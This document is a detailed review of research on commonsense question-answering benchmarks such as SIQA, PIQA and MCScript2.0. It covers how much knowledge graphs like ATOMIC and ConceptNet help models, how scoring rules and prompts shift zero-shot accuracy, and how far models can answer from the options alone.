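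In the integration step, Bauer and Bansal examined why accuracy changed. They looked at the questions where BERT changed its answer after receiving facts and checked whether the new answer was the one with the most useful fact. They also tested the model on knowledge taken directly from ATOMIC.

### How many questions the graphs cover

The table gives the share of questions for which the program found facts using the strict filter and a search that linked the question to the option.

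| | ATOMIC: at least one option | ATOMIC: every option | ConceptNet: at least one option | ConceptNet: every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | 77% | 2% | 66% | 6% |
| PIQA | 24% | 8% | 32% | 8% |
| MCScript2.0 | 90% | 88% | 90% | 54% |

ATOMIC covers more of SIQA and ConceptNet covers more of PIQA, as the researchers expected. The two graphs each cover 90% of MCScript2.0, but ATOMIC has a fact for both options much more often.

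Part of the difference between the sets comes from their format. An MCScript2.0 story has many more words to match than a PIQA goal. PIQA's two solutions often differ by only one or two words, so they tend to match the same facts, which the strict filter rejects. A low figure for PIQA therefore doesn't mean that the graph lacks physical knowledge.

Coverage also matters for the accuracy results. Bauer and Bansal tested only questions with a fact for every option, so their strictest test of ATOMIC on SIQA left out 98% of the questions.

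### The gains in accuracy

| Set | Graph | BERT without facts | Facts in training and test | Facts in training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | ATOMIC | 38.1% | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| PIQA | ATOMIC | 50.6% | 61.2% | 64.9% |
| PIQA | ConceptNet | 49.0% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| PIQA | WikiHow | 53.5% | 68.3% | 69.0% |
| MCScript2.0 | ATOMIC | 80.3% | 83.0% | 79.6% |
| MCScript2.0 | ConceptNet | 78.6% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

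The table lists the largest gain for each pairing. From these gains, Bauer and Bansal concluded that ATOMIC best matches SIQA and MCScript2.0, and that ConceptNet and WikiHow best match PIQA. The evidence is much weaker than it looks from the table, particularly for SIQA and PIQA.

#### SIQA

SIQA has 1,954 development questions, so 2% of them is about 40. The three percentages in the SIQA row exactly match 16, 18 and 17 correct answers out of 42. If the test used 42 questions, ATOMIC's gain of 4.8 points is two more correct answers. With so few questions, sampling error alone is about 15 points either way.

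BERT without facts also started very low, at 38.1%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, probably because it had only about 700 training questions. In the other three tests of ATOMIC on SIQA, which used looser searches or filters, BERT alone scored between 60% and 62%, and adding facts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points. ConceptNet left accuracy unchanged in one test and lowered it in the rest, in one case from 54.1% to 45.0%.

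#### PIQA

On PIQA, BERT scored about 50% without facts, which is no better than guessing between two options, and 66.4% and 69.0% with them. The higher scores are close to the 67% that BERT-large gets without any graph when it trains on all of PIQA's training questions.

The gains were also largest when the test questions contained no ConceptNet facts, so the model could not have been looking up the answers there. Bauer and Bansal suggest that the graph may have acted as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Plain BERT may also have failed to learn in these runs, since Bisk and colleagues had found fine-tuning on PIQA unstable, especially for BERT.

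Both explanations fit the result for ATOMIC, which is about people's wants and feelings but still raised accuracy on PIQA by 14 points in the same setting. When Bauer and Bansal loosened the filter, BERT scored 70.5% without facts and 54.5% with facts on the questions that ConceptNet covered.

Another result is better evidence that ConceptNet helps with PIQA. When the program had to link the goal to the solution, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 66.5% with the facts present, and fell to 59.9% when the researchers removed them from the test. We would expect this if the model was using the facts. But the result covers 8% of the questions, about 150 in the validation set, so the gain is about nine correct answers.

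#### MCScript2.0

Of the three matches, ATOMIC with MCScript2.0 has the strongest accuracy evidence. The result covers 88% of the questions, or nearly 1,800 in the development set, so the 2.7-point gain is about 48 more correct answers. The gain disappears when the facts are missing at test time. ATOMIC's entries about what a person needs to do beforehand and wants to do next resemble the steps of a script, which may be why a graph of social events suits stories about baking and camping.

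There are still reasons for caution about the gain from ATOMIC. BERT without facts scored 82.6% on a different selection of MCScript2.0 questions, 0.4 points below the best score with ATOMIC. In the other three tests of ATOMIC, the facts lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points.

Bauer and Bansal reported results for 28 combinations of set, graph, search and filter across all three sets. Adding facts to both training and test questions raised accuracy in 10 combinations, lowered it in 17 and made no difference in one. With that many attempts, luck likely contributed to some of the best results.

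### Whether the facts were relevant

Bauer and Bansal also judged the facts the program found for 100 question-answer pairs from each set. They checked whether the program had connected the right concepts and whether the fact was relevant to the missing piece of reasoning.

| | Right concepts: ATOMIC | Right concepts: ConceptNet | Relevant fact: ATOMIC | Relevant fact: ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
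| SIQA | 89% | 91% | 66% | 18% |
| PIQA | 48% | 82% | 16% | 22% |
| MCScript2.0 | 75% | 74% | 31% | 43% |

These ratings are much stronger evidence than the accuracy results that ATOMIC suits SIQA. Both graphs connected the right concepts about nine times in ten, but ATOMIC's facts were relevant 66% of the time and ConceptNet's only 18%. The link between "keep" and "get rid" is a typical irrelevant fact, since it is true but has no bearing on what a person would do. The researchers did the rating themselves and expected one graph to do better, but that could not easily explain a gap of 48 points.

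On PIQA, each graph supplied a relevant fact less than a quarter of the time, which makes it even harder to attribute a 17-point gain to ConceptNet's facts.

On MCScript2.0, ConceptNet's facts were rated relevant more often than ATOMIC's, 43% to 31%, but ATOMIC raised accuracy more. Bauer and Bansal suggest that a long story already lets BERT work out the kind of fact ConceptNet offers, so even a relevant one adds nothing. If they are right, a useful fact has to be both relevant and new to the model. But the ratings come from only 100 pairs per graph, and a difference of 12 points is within sampling error. The accuracies come from different selections of questions, 88% of the set for ATOMIC and 54% for ConceptNet, so they aren't strictly comparable either.

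For the integration step, the researchers examined 40 SIQA questions from their best ATOMIC setting, close to the whole selection. In 93% of the cases where BERT changed its answer, the new answer was the one whose fact had the best line of reasoning. When BERT switched to a right answer, the probability it gave that answer rose by 19.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 points when it switched to a wrong one. BERT was evidently using the facts, but too few answers changed to show that this makes it more accurate in general.

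#### Quizzing the model on ATOMIC

The quiz questions came directly from ATOMIC. One gives the event "PersonX puts out a fire" and asks what happens next. The options are that the person wants to receive recognition or needs to receive recognition. Other questions test whether the model can identify which person an inference is about, or replace a key word with its opposite.

BERT trained on SIQA with ATOMIC facts was better than plain BERT at telling feelings from wants (77% accuracy, up from 52%) and feelings from needs (75%, up from 49%). It was worse on some other pairs, such as intentions and personality traits, where accuracy fell from 79% to 65%.

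Some of the improvement on questions about feelings may come from grammar. In ATOMIC, a feeling is usually an adjective, such as "accomplished", while a want usually begins with "to". Even before any further training, BERT chose correctly between "feels" and "wants" to fill a blank 94% of the time.

On items that require telling who wants or feels something, ATOMIC's facts left accuracy the same or lowered it by up to 5 points. So the facts, at least in this form, did not fix one of the two common mistakes that Sap and colleagues found in BERT-large on SIQA, which is mixing up the people in a story.

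### Graphs and the benchmarks made from them

ATOMIC's relevance to SIQA is partly built in, because a search of ATOMIC often leads back to the events from which Sap and colleagues made the questions. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *How Additional Knowledge can Improve Natural Language Commonsense Question Answering?*, sorted outside knowledge by this kind of relationship:

- **Directly derived:** the benchmark comes straight from the source. Their example is aNLI, in which a model reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks the more likely explanation of what happened in between. Its makers used two collections of short stories.
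- **Partially derived:** the benchmark started from the source, but people added a good deal. Their example is SIQA with ATOMIC.
- **Relevant:** the benchmark's makers did not use the source, but it covers similar things. Their example is PIQA with WikiHow.

For each option, a search engine found 50 sentences and a second program chose the ten best. The most successful model processed each sentence separately with the question and the option, and learned how much weight to give it. The researchers also tried training the model on the whole knowledge source beforehand. The table shows test accuracy for BERT-large and RoBERTa, with the best method for each.

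| Benchmark | BERT alone | BERT with facts | RoBERTa alone | RoBERTa with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 66.8% | 75.0% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| SIQA | 64.5% | 67.2% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| PIQA | 69.2% | 72.3% | 79.4% | 78.2% |

Adding retrieved sentences raised BERT's accuracy most on aNLI, whose stories came directly from the source of those sentences, and by about 3 points each on SIQA and PIQA. RoBERTa, the stronger model, gained much less on aNLI and SIQA and lost a point on PIQA. Mitra and colleagues concluded that the retrieved sentences distracted RoBERTa, which already had more useful knowledge from its original training.

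Unlike Bauer and Bansal, they used each benchmark's full test set, so these modest gains are the more trustworthy estimate of how much a graph could help models of that time. Validation scores were again higher. BERT's best variant reached 76.8% on PIQA's validation questions, 4.5 points above its test score, after the researchers had compared nine variants on those questions.

#### Facts that nearly are the answer

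One SIQA question closely matches an entry in its source, ATOMIC. In the question, Kendall has taken the dog to a new dog park, and the solver must choose what Kendall will want to do next. The search found an ATOMIC entry in which a person who takes a dog to the dog park then wants to socialize with other dog owners. A reader could choose the correct option, to meet other dog owners, from that entry alone.

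BERT still chose walking the dog as its answer even though it was given the entry, so retrieving the right fact does not guarantee a right answer.

The search helped less on PIQA, because a how-to guide may reach the same goal in a different way. One question is whether to put salt or sugar on a burnt tongue. The search found a WikiHow guide on this subject, but the sentence it returned recommends menthol chewing gum. Overall, the added sentences corrected 359 of BERT's wrong answers on PIQA and made 166 of its right answers wrong.

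Near copies of the answers explain little of the accuracy that models gain on SIQA from ATOMIC, its source. Mitra and colleagues limited the facts to those from the training material, which should have removed most of the gain if it came from such copies. RoBERTa's accuracy on SIQA's development questions fell only from 79.5% to 78.9%, or about 13 questions. SIQA and ATOMIC mainly share the kind of inference they require.

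#### A test with the overlapping facts removed

In *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (2020), Ma, Ilievski and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained their models on questions that a program generated from each graph, never on the benchmarks' own questions. In one ATOMIC question, Robin takes the Fifth, and the model has to choose what Robin wanted to do as a result: "go to the cinema", "withhold information" or "hear what they think". The right answer comes from the ATOMIC entry, and the distractors are endings of the same kind from unrelated entries.

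ATOMIC was the source for 535,000 training questions. These left out the parts of ATOMIC behind SIQA's development and test questions, so RoBERTa didn't train on the source of any question in those sets. Another 157,000 training questions came from ConceptNet combined with WordNet, which records relations between words, and Wikidata, which records general facts.

| What RoBERTa-large trained on | SIQA | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | aNLI |
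|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 47.3% | 67.6% | 45.0% | 65.5% |
| Questions from ATOMIC | 63.1% | 72.1% | 64.2% | 70.8% |
| Questions from ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata | 54.8% | 72.0% | 67.9% | 70.0% |
| The benchmark's own training questions | 76.6% | 79.2% | 78.5% | 85.6% |

ATOMIC raises accuracy on SIQA, which was built from ATOMIC, by 8.3 points more than ConceptNet and the graphs grouped with it. The ConceptNet group raises accuracy by 3.7 points more than ATOMIC on CommonsenseQA, which was built from ConceptNet. The two sources raise accuracy equally on PIQA, which was not built from a graph.

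aNLI gives the most telling comparison. Like SIQA, it is about what people do and why, but it did not come from ATOMIC. There ATOMIC's advantage shrinks to 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. So ATOMIC's large lead on SIQA overstates its value for reasoning about people in general.

Practice with the question format also accounts for part of the gains. Ma and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to fill in hidden words in ATOMIC's facts, written as plain sentences. This raised its SIQA accuracy only to 53.9%, compared with 63.1% for the same facts turned into questions, and lowered its PIQA accuracy from 67.6% to 65.8%. The artificial questions from ATOMIC have three options and ask about wants, needs and feelings, as SIQA's do, so a model that practices on them learns the form of SIQA's questions along with the facts. The questions from ConceptNet and its companion graphs raised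 SIQA accuracy by 7.5 points although those graphs contain little about people's motives, which also suggests that practice helps.

### Overlap between graph and question

Two of the same researchers, Kaixin Ma and Jonathan Francis, had already argued with colleagues in *Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering* (2019) that this overlap decides whether a graph helps. They tested ConceptNet and ATOMIC on CommonsenseQA and on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues from English exams, but not on SIQA or PIQA. Their system was BERT with added layers that compared the options with one another.

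The experiments added outside knowledge in two ways. In one, the system looked up facts for each question and learned how much weight to give them. In the other, BERT was trained on a large body of everyday facts before it saw the benchmark.

On CommonsenseQA, looking up ConceptNet facts raised accuracy from 64.1% to 67.3%. Here too, the search often found the facts used to write the question. For a question about where a revolving door serves as a security measure, it retrieved the ConceptNet links that a worker had used to write it. ConceptNet links revolving doors to all five options, including a library and a mall, and only a further link between banks and security favors the correct answer, a bank.

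On DREAM, looking up facts from either graph changed accuracy by half a point at most. Training BERT on ATOMIC beforehand lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 58.8% on DREAM's test questions and from 64.1% to 61.2% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy fell by 22 points on 54 DREAM questions that only require matching an option to the dialogue, but it did not fall on 60 that require both commonsense and summarizing the dialogue.

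The researchers concluded that outside knowledge helps only when it matches the type of question. They noted that training on ATOMIC improved accuracy on CommonsenseQA questions about desires, which resemble ATOMIC's entries about what people want, even though overall accuracy fell. But the two groups of these questions had only 28 and 27 items, and training added one and two correct answers. Their finding that looking up facts is safer than training on them is more reliable, since a model can ignore a fact it has looked up.

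#### Models that ignore what the facts mean

A gain in accuracy from a knowledge graph doesn't prove that the model used the graph's facts. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained models on CommonsenseQA and a science benchmark with ConceptNet attached, then froze the models and scrambled the graph. One method was to swap the relations between randomly chosen facts, so a link between "child" and "classroom" might change from "located at" to "antonym". They could alter the graph extensively with little or no loss of accuracy, although people would find the altered facts useless.

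Raman and colleagues did not test SIQA, PIQA or MCScript2.0, and they built their models on the smaller version of BERT. Still, a scrambled graph is a useful control, because without one researchers can't tell whether a gain comes from the content of the facts or from a side effect of adding them, such as the regularizing effect that Bauer and Bansal suspected on PIQA.

### Knowledge graphs and newer models

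Researchers still train small models on questions made from ATOMIC, and the method still works. *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026) collects results for DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 443 million parameters, and for several larger language models, none of them trained on SIQA's or PIQA's own questions. The paper's own system also uses a machine-generated image for each question.

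| Model | Knowledge graph | SIQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, no further training | None | 47.8% | 44.8% |
| DeBERTa | ATOMIC | 62.1% | 78.0% |
| DeBERTa with images | An extended ATOMIC | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | None | 69.7% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 | None | 57.0% | 73.0% |

The gain from ATOMIC is large, but DeBERTa's 44.8% on PIQA is below chance, so part of the gain must come from learning how to score answer options. ChatGPT, without a knowledge graph, scored slightly higher on both sets than the best small model. When Park and colleagues used ConceptNet to help choose an existing image for each question, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.1% on SIQA and fell from 81.3% to 81.2% on PIQA.

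Park and colleagues write that their small model beats GPT-4, based on a score of 57% for GPT-4 on SIQA that they took from an earlier paper. Sap and colleagues measured 79% in March 2023. How researchers prompt a large model can evidently matter more than a knowledge graph does.

The largest recent gain on PIQA comes from systems that convert part of ConceptNet into vectors and feed them directly into a language model. In *The Graph Language*, Pirrò (2026) reports 89.7% for one such system, built on FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model from 2022. The same model fine-tuned without a graph scored 65.6%. That figure, like most of the paper's comparison figures, comes from *Question-guided Knowledge Graph Re-scoring and Injection for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024), whose similar system reached 90.1%.

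The 24-point gain on PIQA starts from a suspiciously low figure, most likely because the model without a graph trained badly, as BERT probably did in Bauer and Bansal's experiment. RoBERTa-large, a model about one-thirtieth the size, reached 79.2% on PIQA's validation questions after ordinary fine-tuning in 2020. The 2024 system's gains over a comparable model without a graph were also much smaller on the other three benchmarks, between 1 and 6 points. A run with a scrambled ConceptNet would help test this explanation.

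Simply adding ConceptNet facts to FLAN-T5's prompt did not help on PIQA. Of the three methods Pirrò lists, one left accuracy almost unchanged (56.8%, compared with 56.6% without facts), and the other two lowered it to 53.2% and 51.7%. Putting facts in the prompt would be the most natural way to use a knowledge graph with a current chatbot, but FLAN-T5 is a poor guide to how current chatbots would respond.

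No published test appears to compare a leading model from 2025 or 2026 on SIQA or PIQA with and without a knowledge graph. Recent work on combining graphs with language models tends to use other benchmarks. For example, *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) tests ConceptNet on CommonsenseQA, which was built from ConceptNet and so again favors the graph.

The older results suggest that a current model would gain little from outside knowledge. RoBERTa gained less than BERT from the same facts, and lost accuracy on PIQA. The Baidu model scored 96.0% on PIQA without a graph. If ConceptNet or WikiHow corrected half of its remaining errors and caused no new ones, its score would rise by two points. SIQA leaves more room for improvement, but a graph can help only with errors that come from a missing fact, not with questions whose official answer is disputed.

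## How much accuracy survives when the question is removed

Changing how a model's answers are scored can sometimes affect its accuracy about as much as giving it a knowledge graph. An earlier study reported that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, scored 41.1% on SIQA, and 47.5% with commonsense facts generated by the program COMET. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports 46.7% for GPT-2 with no added facts, after changing how the questions are presented and scored. Adding ATOMIC facts to the paper's own models left SIQA accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.6 points. The paper also measures how much accuracy remains when the questions are hidden.

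### How a language model picks an option without training

A language model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Researchers can use these probabilities to get an answer from a model that hasn't been trained on the benchmark. They put the question, or prompt, in front of each option and calculate the probability the model gives to the option's words. The most probable option counts as the model's answer.

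The probability of a whole option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers add the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying them:

S = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt and *y₁* to *yₙ* are the tokens of the option. Each logarithm is zero or negative, and a sum closer to zero means a more probable option. Every extra token lowers the sum, so this rule favors short options. A common remedy is to compare the average per token, *S* / *n*.

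An invented example shows how much the division matters. The goal is to keep bread dough from drying out, and each word counts as one token.

| Option | Words | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave it uncovered | 3 | −6 | −2.0 |
| cover it with a clean damp kitchen towel | 8 | −12 | −1.5 |

The model chooses to leave the dough uncovered if the options are scored by the sum, because −6 is higher than −12, but it chooses the towel if they are scored by the average. Its probabilities are the same in both cases, so whether the answer is right depends only on the scoring rule.

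Averaging has its own bias: it tends to favor long options, because the later words of a long phrase are often easy to predict, as "towel" is after "kitchen". Hoffmann and colleagues saw this tendency on both PIQA and SIQA, but it did not distort their results, because right answers in these sets are not systematically longer or shorter than wrong ones.

A third rule, pointwise mutual information, measures how much the prompt raises the probability of an option:

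PMI = log p(option | prompt) − log p(option)

Suppose that without the goal, the sums in the example are −7 for the uncovered dough and −20 for the towel. Adding the goal then raises the first sum by 1 and the second by 8, so the rule picks the towel. An option doesn't score higher under this rule for being likely regardless of the question, so the rule can be less accurate than averaging on a set where the right answers are likely sentences in themselves.

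### How far the scoring rule and the prompt move accuracy

Hoffmann and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to measure the effects of changing the scoring rule, the prompt format, and whether the score covered only the option or the question as well.

| Set | Worst settings | Best settings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 50.8% | 70.5% | 19.7 points |
| PIQA | 62.5% | 78.7% | 16.2 points |
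| SIQA | 43.9% | 48.5% | 4.6 points |
| WinoGrande | 59.7% | 62.0% | 2.3 points |

They changed one kind of setting at a time, so the full range of scores may be wider. The scoring rule usually mattered most. On SIQA, the largest gain came from turning questions into statements. The model scored "Tracy is very generous", which looks more like ordinary text than "How would you describe Tracy?" followed by "very generous".

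Solved examples may have helped on SIQA for a similar reason. With 64 of them in the prompt, the largest model's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 57.5% on SIQA but only from 80.5% to 81.5% on PIQA. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the larger gain on SIQA to its less natural wording, which examples make familiar.

The 16-point range on PIQA is larger than the gap between BERT-large and RoBERTa-large when PIQA was released, so zero-shot scores from different papers are hard to compare unless both papers report their settings. Many newer tests show the model all the options at once and ask it to choose one. *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (2026) distinguishes this method from scoring each option on its own. Switching to it raised SIQA scores by up to 24%, so the way of asking can matter as much as the scoring rule.

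### Gopher with the question hidden

The answer-only baseline is a model's accuracy when it is given the answer options but not the context or question. For a language model, this means scoring each option without a prompt. If the options contained no clues to the correct answer, this accuracy would be close to chance.

Hoffmann and colleagues ran this baseline on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model from 2021 that stronger models have long since replaced. Its developers had filtered its training data to remove documents that overlapped heavily with the benchmarks, so memorized answers are a less likely explanation for its scores.

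On PIQA, Gopher scored 80.5% with the goal and 73.2% without it. On SIQA, it scored 50.2% with the context and question and 36.3% without them. The share of the gain over chance that remains without the question is:

- PIQA: (73.2 − 50) / (80.5 − 50) = 23.2 / 30.5 = 76%
- SIQA: (36.3 − 33.3) / (50.2 − 33.3) = 3.0 / 16.9 = 18%

Gopher still scored 73.2% on PIQA without seeing the goal, keeping about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. On SIQA, it kept less than a fifth of its advantage without the question, and the remaining 3 points are only slightly more than the sampling error on 1,954 questions. Always choosing the longest option does about as well as guessing on both benchmarks, so answer length does not explain the PIQA result.

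The 76% does not measure the share of questions on which Gopher ignored the goal, because the model may have answered somewhat different questions correctly in the two tests, and it may have used the goal even on questions it could have answered from the solutions alone.

The same baseline for five smaller models, trained on the same kind of text, shows what happened as models grew:

| Parameters | PIQA: solutions only | PIQA: with goal | SIQA: answers only | SIQA: with context and question |
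|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 60.2% | 62.6% | 35.5% | 42.0% |
| 117 million | 62.1% | 65.5% | 36.1% | 43.7% |
| 417 million | 65.9% | 70.9% | 36.0% | 45.6% |
| 1.4 billion | 68.4% | 74.4% | 35.8% | 46.9% |
| 7.1 billion | 70.0% | 77.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| 280 billion | 73.2% | 80.5% | 36.3% | 50.2% |

PIQA accuracy rose by 17.9 points from the smallest model to the largest with the goal, and by 13.0 points without it, so most of the apparent progress in physical commonsense did not depend on the goal. The benefit of including the goal grew from 2.4 points to 7.3. On SIQA, accuracy without the question stayed between 35.5% and 36.9% at every size, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the context and question.

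Hoffmann and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between the full score and the answer-only baseline, or using pointwise mutual information, which already accounts for how likely each option is.

### SIQA's test with a trained model

Sap and colleagues had run a similar test on their fine-tuned BERT-large when they released SIQA. They removed the context, the question or both, and measured accuracy on the development questions.

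| What BERT-large sees | Accuracy | Points above chance | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, question and options | 66.0% | 32.7 | 100% |
| Question and options | 52.7% | 19.4 | 59% |
| Context and options | 52.1% | 18.8 | 57% |
| Options only | 45.5% | 12.2 | 37% |

Sap and colleagues concluded that the model needs both the context and the question. When the model starts with only the answer options, adding the question raises accuracy by 7.2 points and adding the context raises it by 6.6. These separate gains sum to 13.8 points, but adding both raises accuracy by 20.5, so about 7 points depend on combining them. For example, neither part alone is enough to work out what Alex will want to do after spilling food.

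BERT-large's answer-only accuracy is still 9 points higher than Gopher's 36.3%, although BERT-large has less than a hundredth as many parameters. This is probably because BERT-large was trained on tens of thousands of SIQA answers marked right or wrong, while Gopher's baseline depends only on how probable each option is as English text. From marked answers, a model can learn habits of the people who wrote them, such as the negative or outlandish wording of many handwritten distractors. Length is unlikely to be one of the cues, since right answers in the training questions average 3.65 tokens and wrong ones 3.58.

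Training on the options also has a large effect on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on the options without the questions. It picked the right option 23% of the time before fine-tuning on options alone and 41% after, compared with 10% by chance. This comparison is cleaner than the one between BERT-large and Gopher because it uses the same model in both conditions.

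### RoBERTa with no question or the wrong one

A baseline can show that the options contain clues, but not that a model uses those clues when it also has the question. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with raising this issue for sentence inference in 2022. They proposed changing the part of the input that a model should use and checking whether its answer changes.

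Shen and Kejriwal (2022), in *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models*, ran similar tests on PIQA, SIQA, HellaSwag and aNLI. They used a RoBERTa system fine-tuned on each set's complete questions and did not train it further. In one test they deleted the question, and in another they replaced it with an unrelated question from the same set. In PIQA the goal counts as the question, and in SIQA the context and question together do.

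When the question is removed or replaced with the wrong one, no option is correct, so an unbiased model should be equally confident in all of them. Shen and Kejriwal call a departure from equal confidence "prior bias" and measure it by the variance of the model's confidence across the options. They also counted how often RoBERTa still chose the option that was correct for the original question.

| Set | Chance | RoBERTa with the wrong question |
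|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 72% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 61% |
| aNLI | 50% | 59% |
| SIQA | 33% | 40% |

On PIQA, RoBERTa chose the solution labeled correct on 72% of questions when the goal was replaced with an unrelated one, and on 73% when the goal was removed. The distribution of its confidence in that solution was similar to when it had the right goal. On SIQA, removing the context and question lowered its average confidence almost to chance.

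For PIQA, this suggests that a model trained on complete questions still relied heavily on the solutions. But a model given an unrelated goal may rely on the solutions because they are the only useful information left, so its choices do not prove that it would ignore a sensible goal.

Another of Shen and Kejriwal's tests fits the same explanation. They replaced the original distractors with four right answers to other, randomly chosen questions in the same set, so RoBERTa had five options. It did better than before on every set except PIQA. The improvement is not surprising, because unrelated answers should be easier to reject than ones written to mislead. On PIQA, the change also removed any difference in plausibility between a genuine solution and an altered one. If RoBERTa had been depending on that difference, its accuracy would fall. The increase from two options to five probably isn't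 the whole explanation, because aNLI also started with two and RoBERTa improved on it.

Shen and Kejriwal looked for a simple cause of the bias and did not find one. The first solution is correct in 49.5% of PIQA's validation questions, so a model would gain almost nothing by always choosing the same position. The options that RoBERTa chose were only slightly longer than the ones it rejected, and nearly all the words that questions shared with options were common ones such as "the". They also found no bias in RoBERTa without fine-tuning, but that version scored at chance even on the complete questions, so the result does not show that fine-tuning caused the bias.

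In the same tests, UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on questions in several formats, scored 75% on PIQA with the right goal, 58% with no goal and 68% with the wrong one. Each figure comes from three samples of 50 questions and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the rise from 58% to 68% may be due to chance.

### Clues that require knowledge

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute answer-only accuracy to surface cues and annotation artifacts. That explanation is reasonable for SIQA's more outlandish handwritten distractors. It also fits the first MCScript, where a logistic regression on simple word counts got most questions right. Answer-only accuracy is weaker evidence of artifacts in PIQA, because some of its wrong solutions are physically absurd.

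In the outdoor pillow example, someone who does not know the goal can still choose the trash bag over the tin can, because blowing into a can achieves nothing. That choice requires the knowledge about cans and bags that PIQA was built to test.

A model that rejects the egg-separating trick only for its awkward use of "place" is relying on an artifact. By contrast, one question quoted by Shen and Kejriwal asks how to turn on an iPad's screen, and the solutions are to press the volume button or the lock button. People do both every day, so without the goal a reader could only guess which solution is correct.

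The published figures for PIQA's answer-only accuracy do not separate these cases. Crude artifacts seem to play a small part. Gopher scored 73.2% without training on PIQA's answers, so it could not have learned the habits of PIQA's writers. In tests by Namjoo and colleagues, simple features such as negation and length barely distinguished PIQA's right solutions from its tricks. The remaining cues are how natural each sentence is as English and how sensible the action is. Both would make a sentence more probable to a language model, and larger models should distinguish both better. So the rise from 60.2% to 73.2% with model size could come from better use of clumsy wording, as Hoffmann and colleagues suggest, or from more physical knowledge.

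Showing people only the two solutions would help settle where the information about the right answer lies. If they also chose correctly about three times in four, much of it would lie in what the solutions describe. If they did little better than guessing, it would more likely lie in patterns that people don't notice.

Accuracy without the goal would be a problem for PIQA even if it came from real knowledge, because the benchmark was meant to test whether a model can match a method to a goal. A model that rejects the tin can without reading the goal knows something about cans, but it has not shown that it can tell a good way of making a pillow from a good way of making something else.

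### How newer models answer from the options alone

Current chatbots can write out their reasoning, which gives researchers some idea of how they choose an answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models on three sets of school, college and graduate questions, none of them PIQA or SIQA. Every model scored well above chance when given only the options. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions, nearly all of which have four options.

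Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 model-dataset combinations when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. The researchers read 180 of the written explanations for ARC. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false options, or looked for what the options had in common.

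The models also tried to guess the missing question. When a model did this and answered correctly, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. The models' written reasoning passed three checks, including whether it mentioned clues the researchers had planted, but Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence because such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

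*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to twelve benchmarks, including PIQA and SIQA, with up to 1,000 questions from each. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each saw only the options, chose one and guessed the question. Another model judged whether the guessed question matched the real one. The audit counted a question as having a shortcut only if the models, by majority, chose the right option without working out the question.

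| | PIQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the options alone | 88% | 52% |
| Right, and counted as a shortcut | 20% | 23% |
| Average of ten models with the question | About 91% | About 80% |

On PIQA, the majority vote without the goal came within about 3 points of the average accuracy with it, which makes the benchmark look almost completely compromised by the usual measure, answer-only accuracy. The comparison exaggerates the problem because the vote combined three of the strongest models, while the average includes several weaker ones. The figures are also not directly comparable with Gopher's, since these models saw both solutions together and could reason about them.

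The question is much easier to infer from the options in PIQA than in SIQA. A PIQA solution usually names the materials and steps, so a reader can often work out the goal. SIQA answers average fewer than four tokens, and one like "mop up" could follow almost any kind of mess.

The shortcut figures may be too high, because a model can also be right by luck. On SIQA, the models chose the wrong option on 48% of questions, and chose the right one without guessing the question on 23%. If they also failed to guess the question whenever they chose wrongly, as they usually did in the 2025 experiments, they were right on 23 of every 71 questions they failed to guess. That is 32%, about what picking at random among three options would give. The same calculation for PIQA gives 20 of 32, or about 63%, compared with 50% by chance, so some of its shortcuts are probably real.

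Balepur and colleagues also checked whether shortcuts inflate the scores of models that do see the question. On PIQA, the ten models averaged 86% on the questions with a shortcut and 92% on the others, the reverse of what one would expect if the models relied heavily on shortcuts. On SIQA, both figures were 80%. For these tests the researchers had each model write its choice, because they considered the probability of a model's first token an unreliable guide to its answer.

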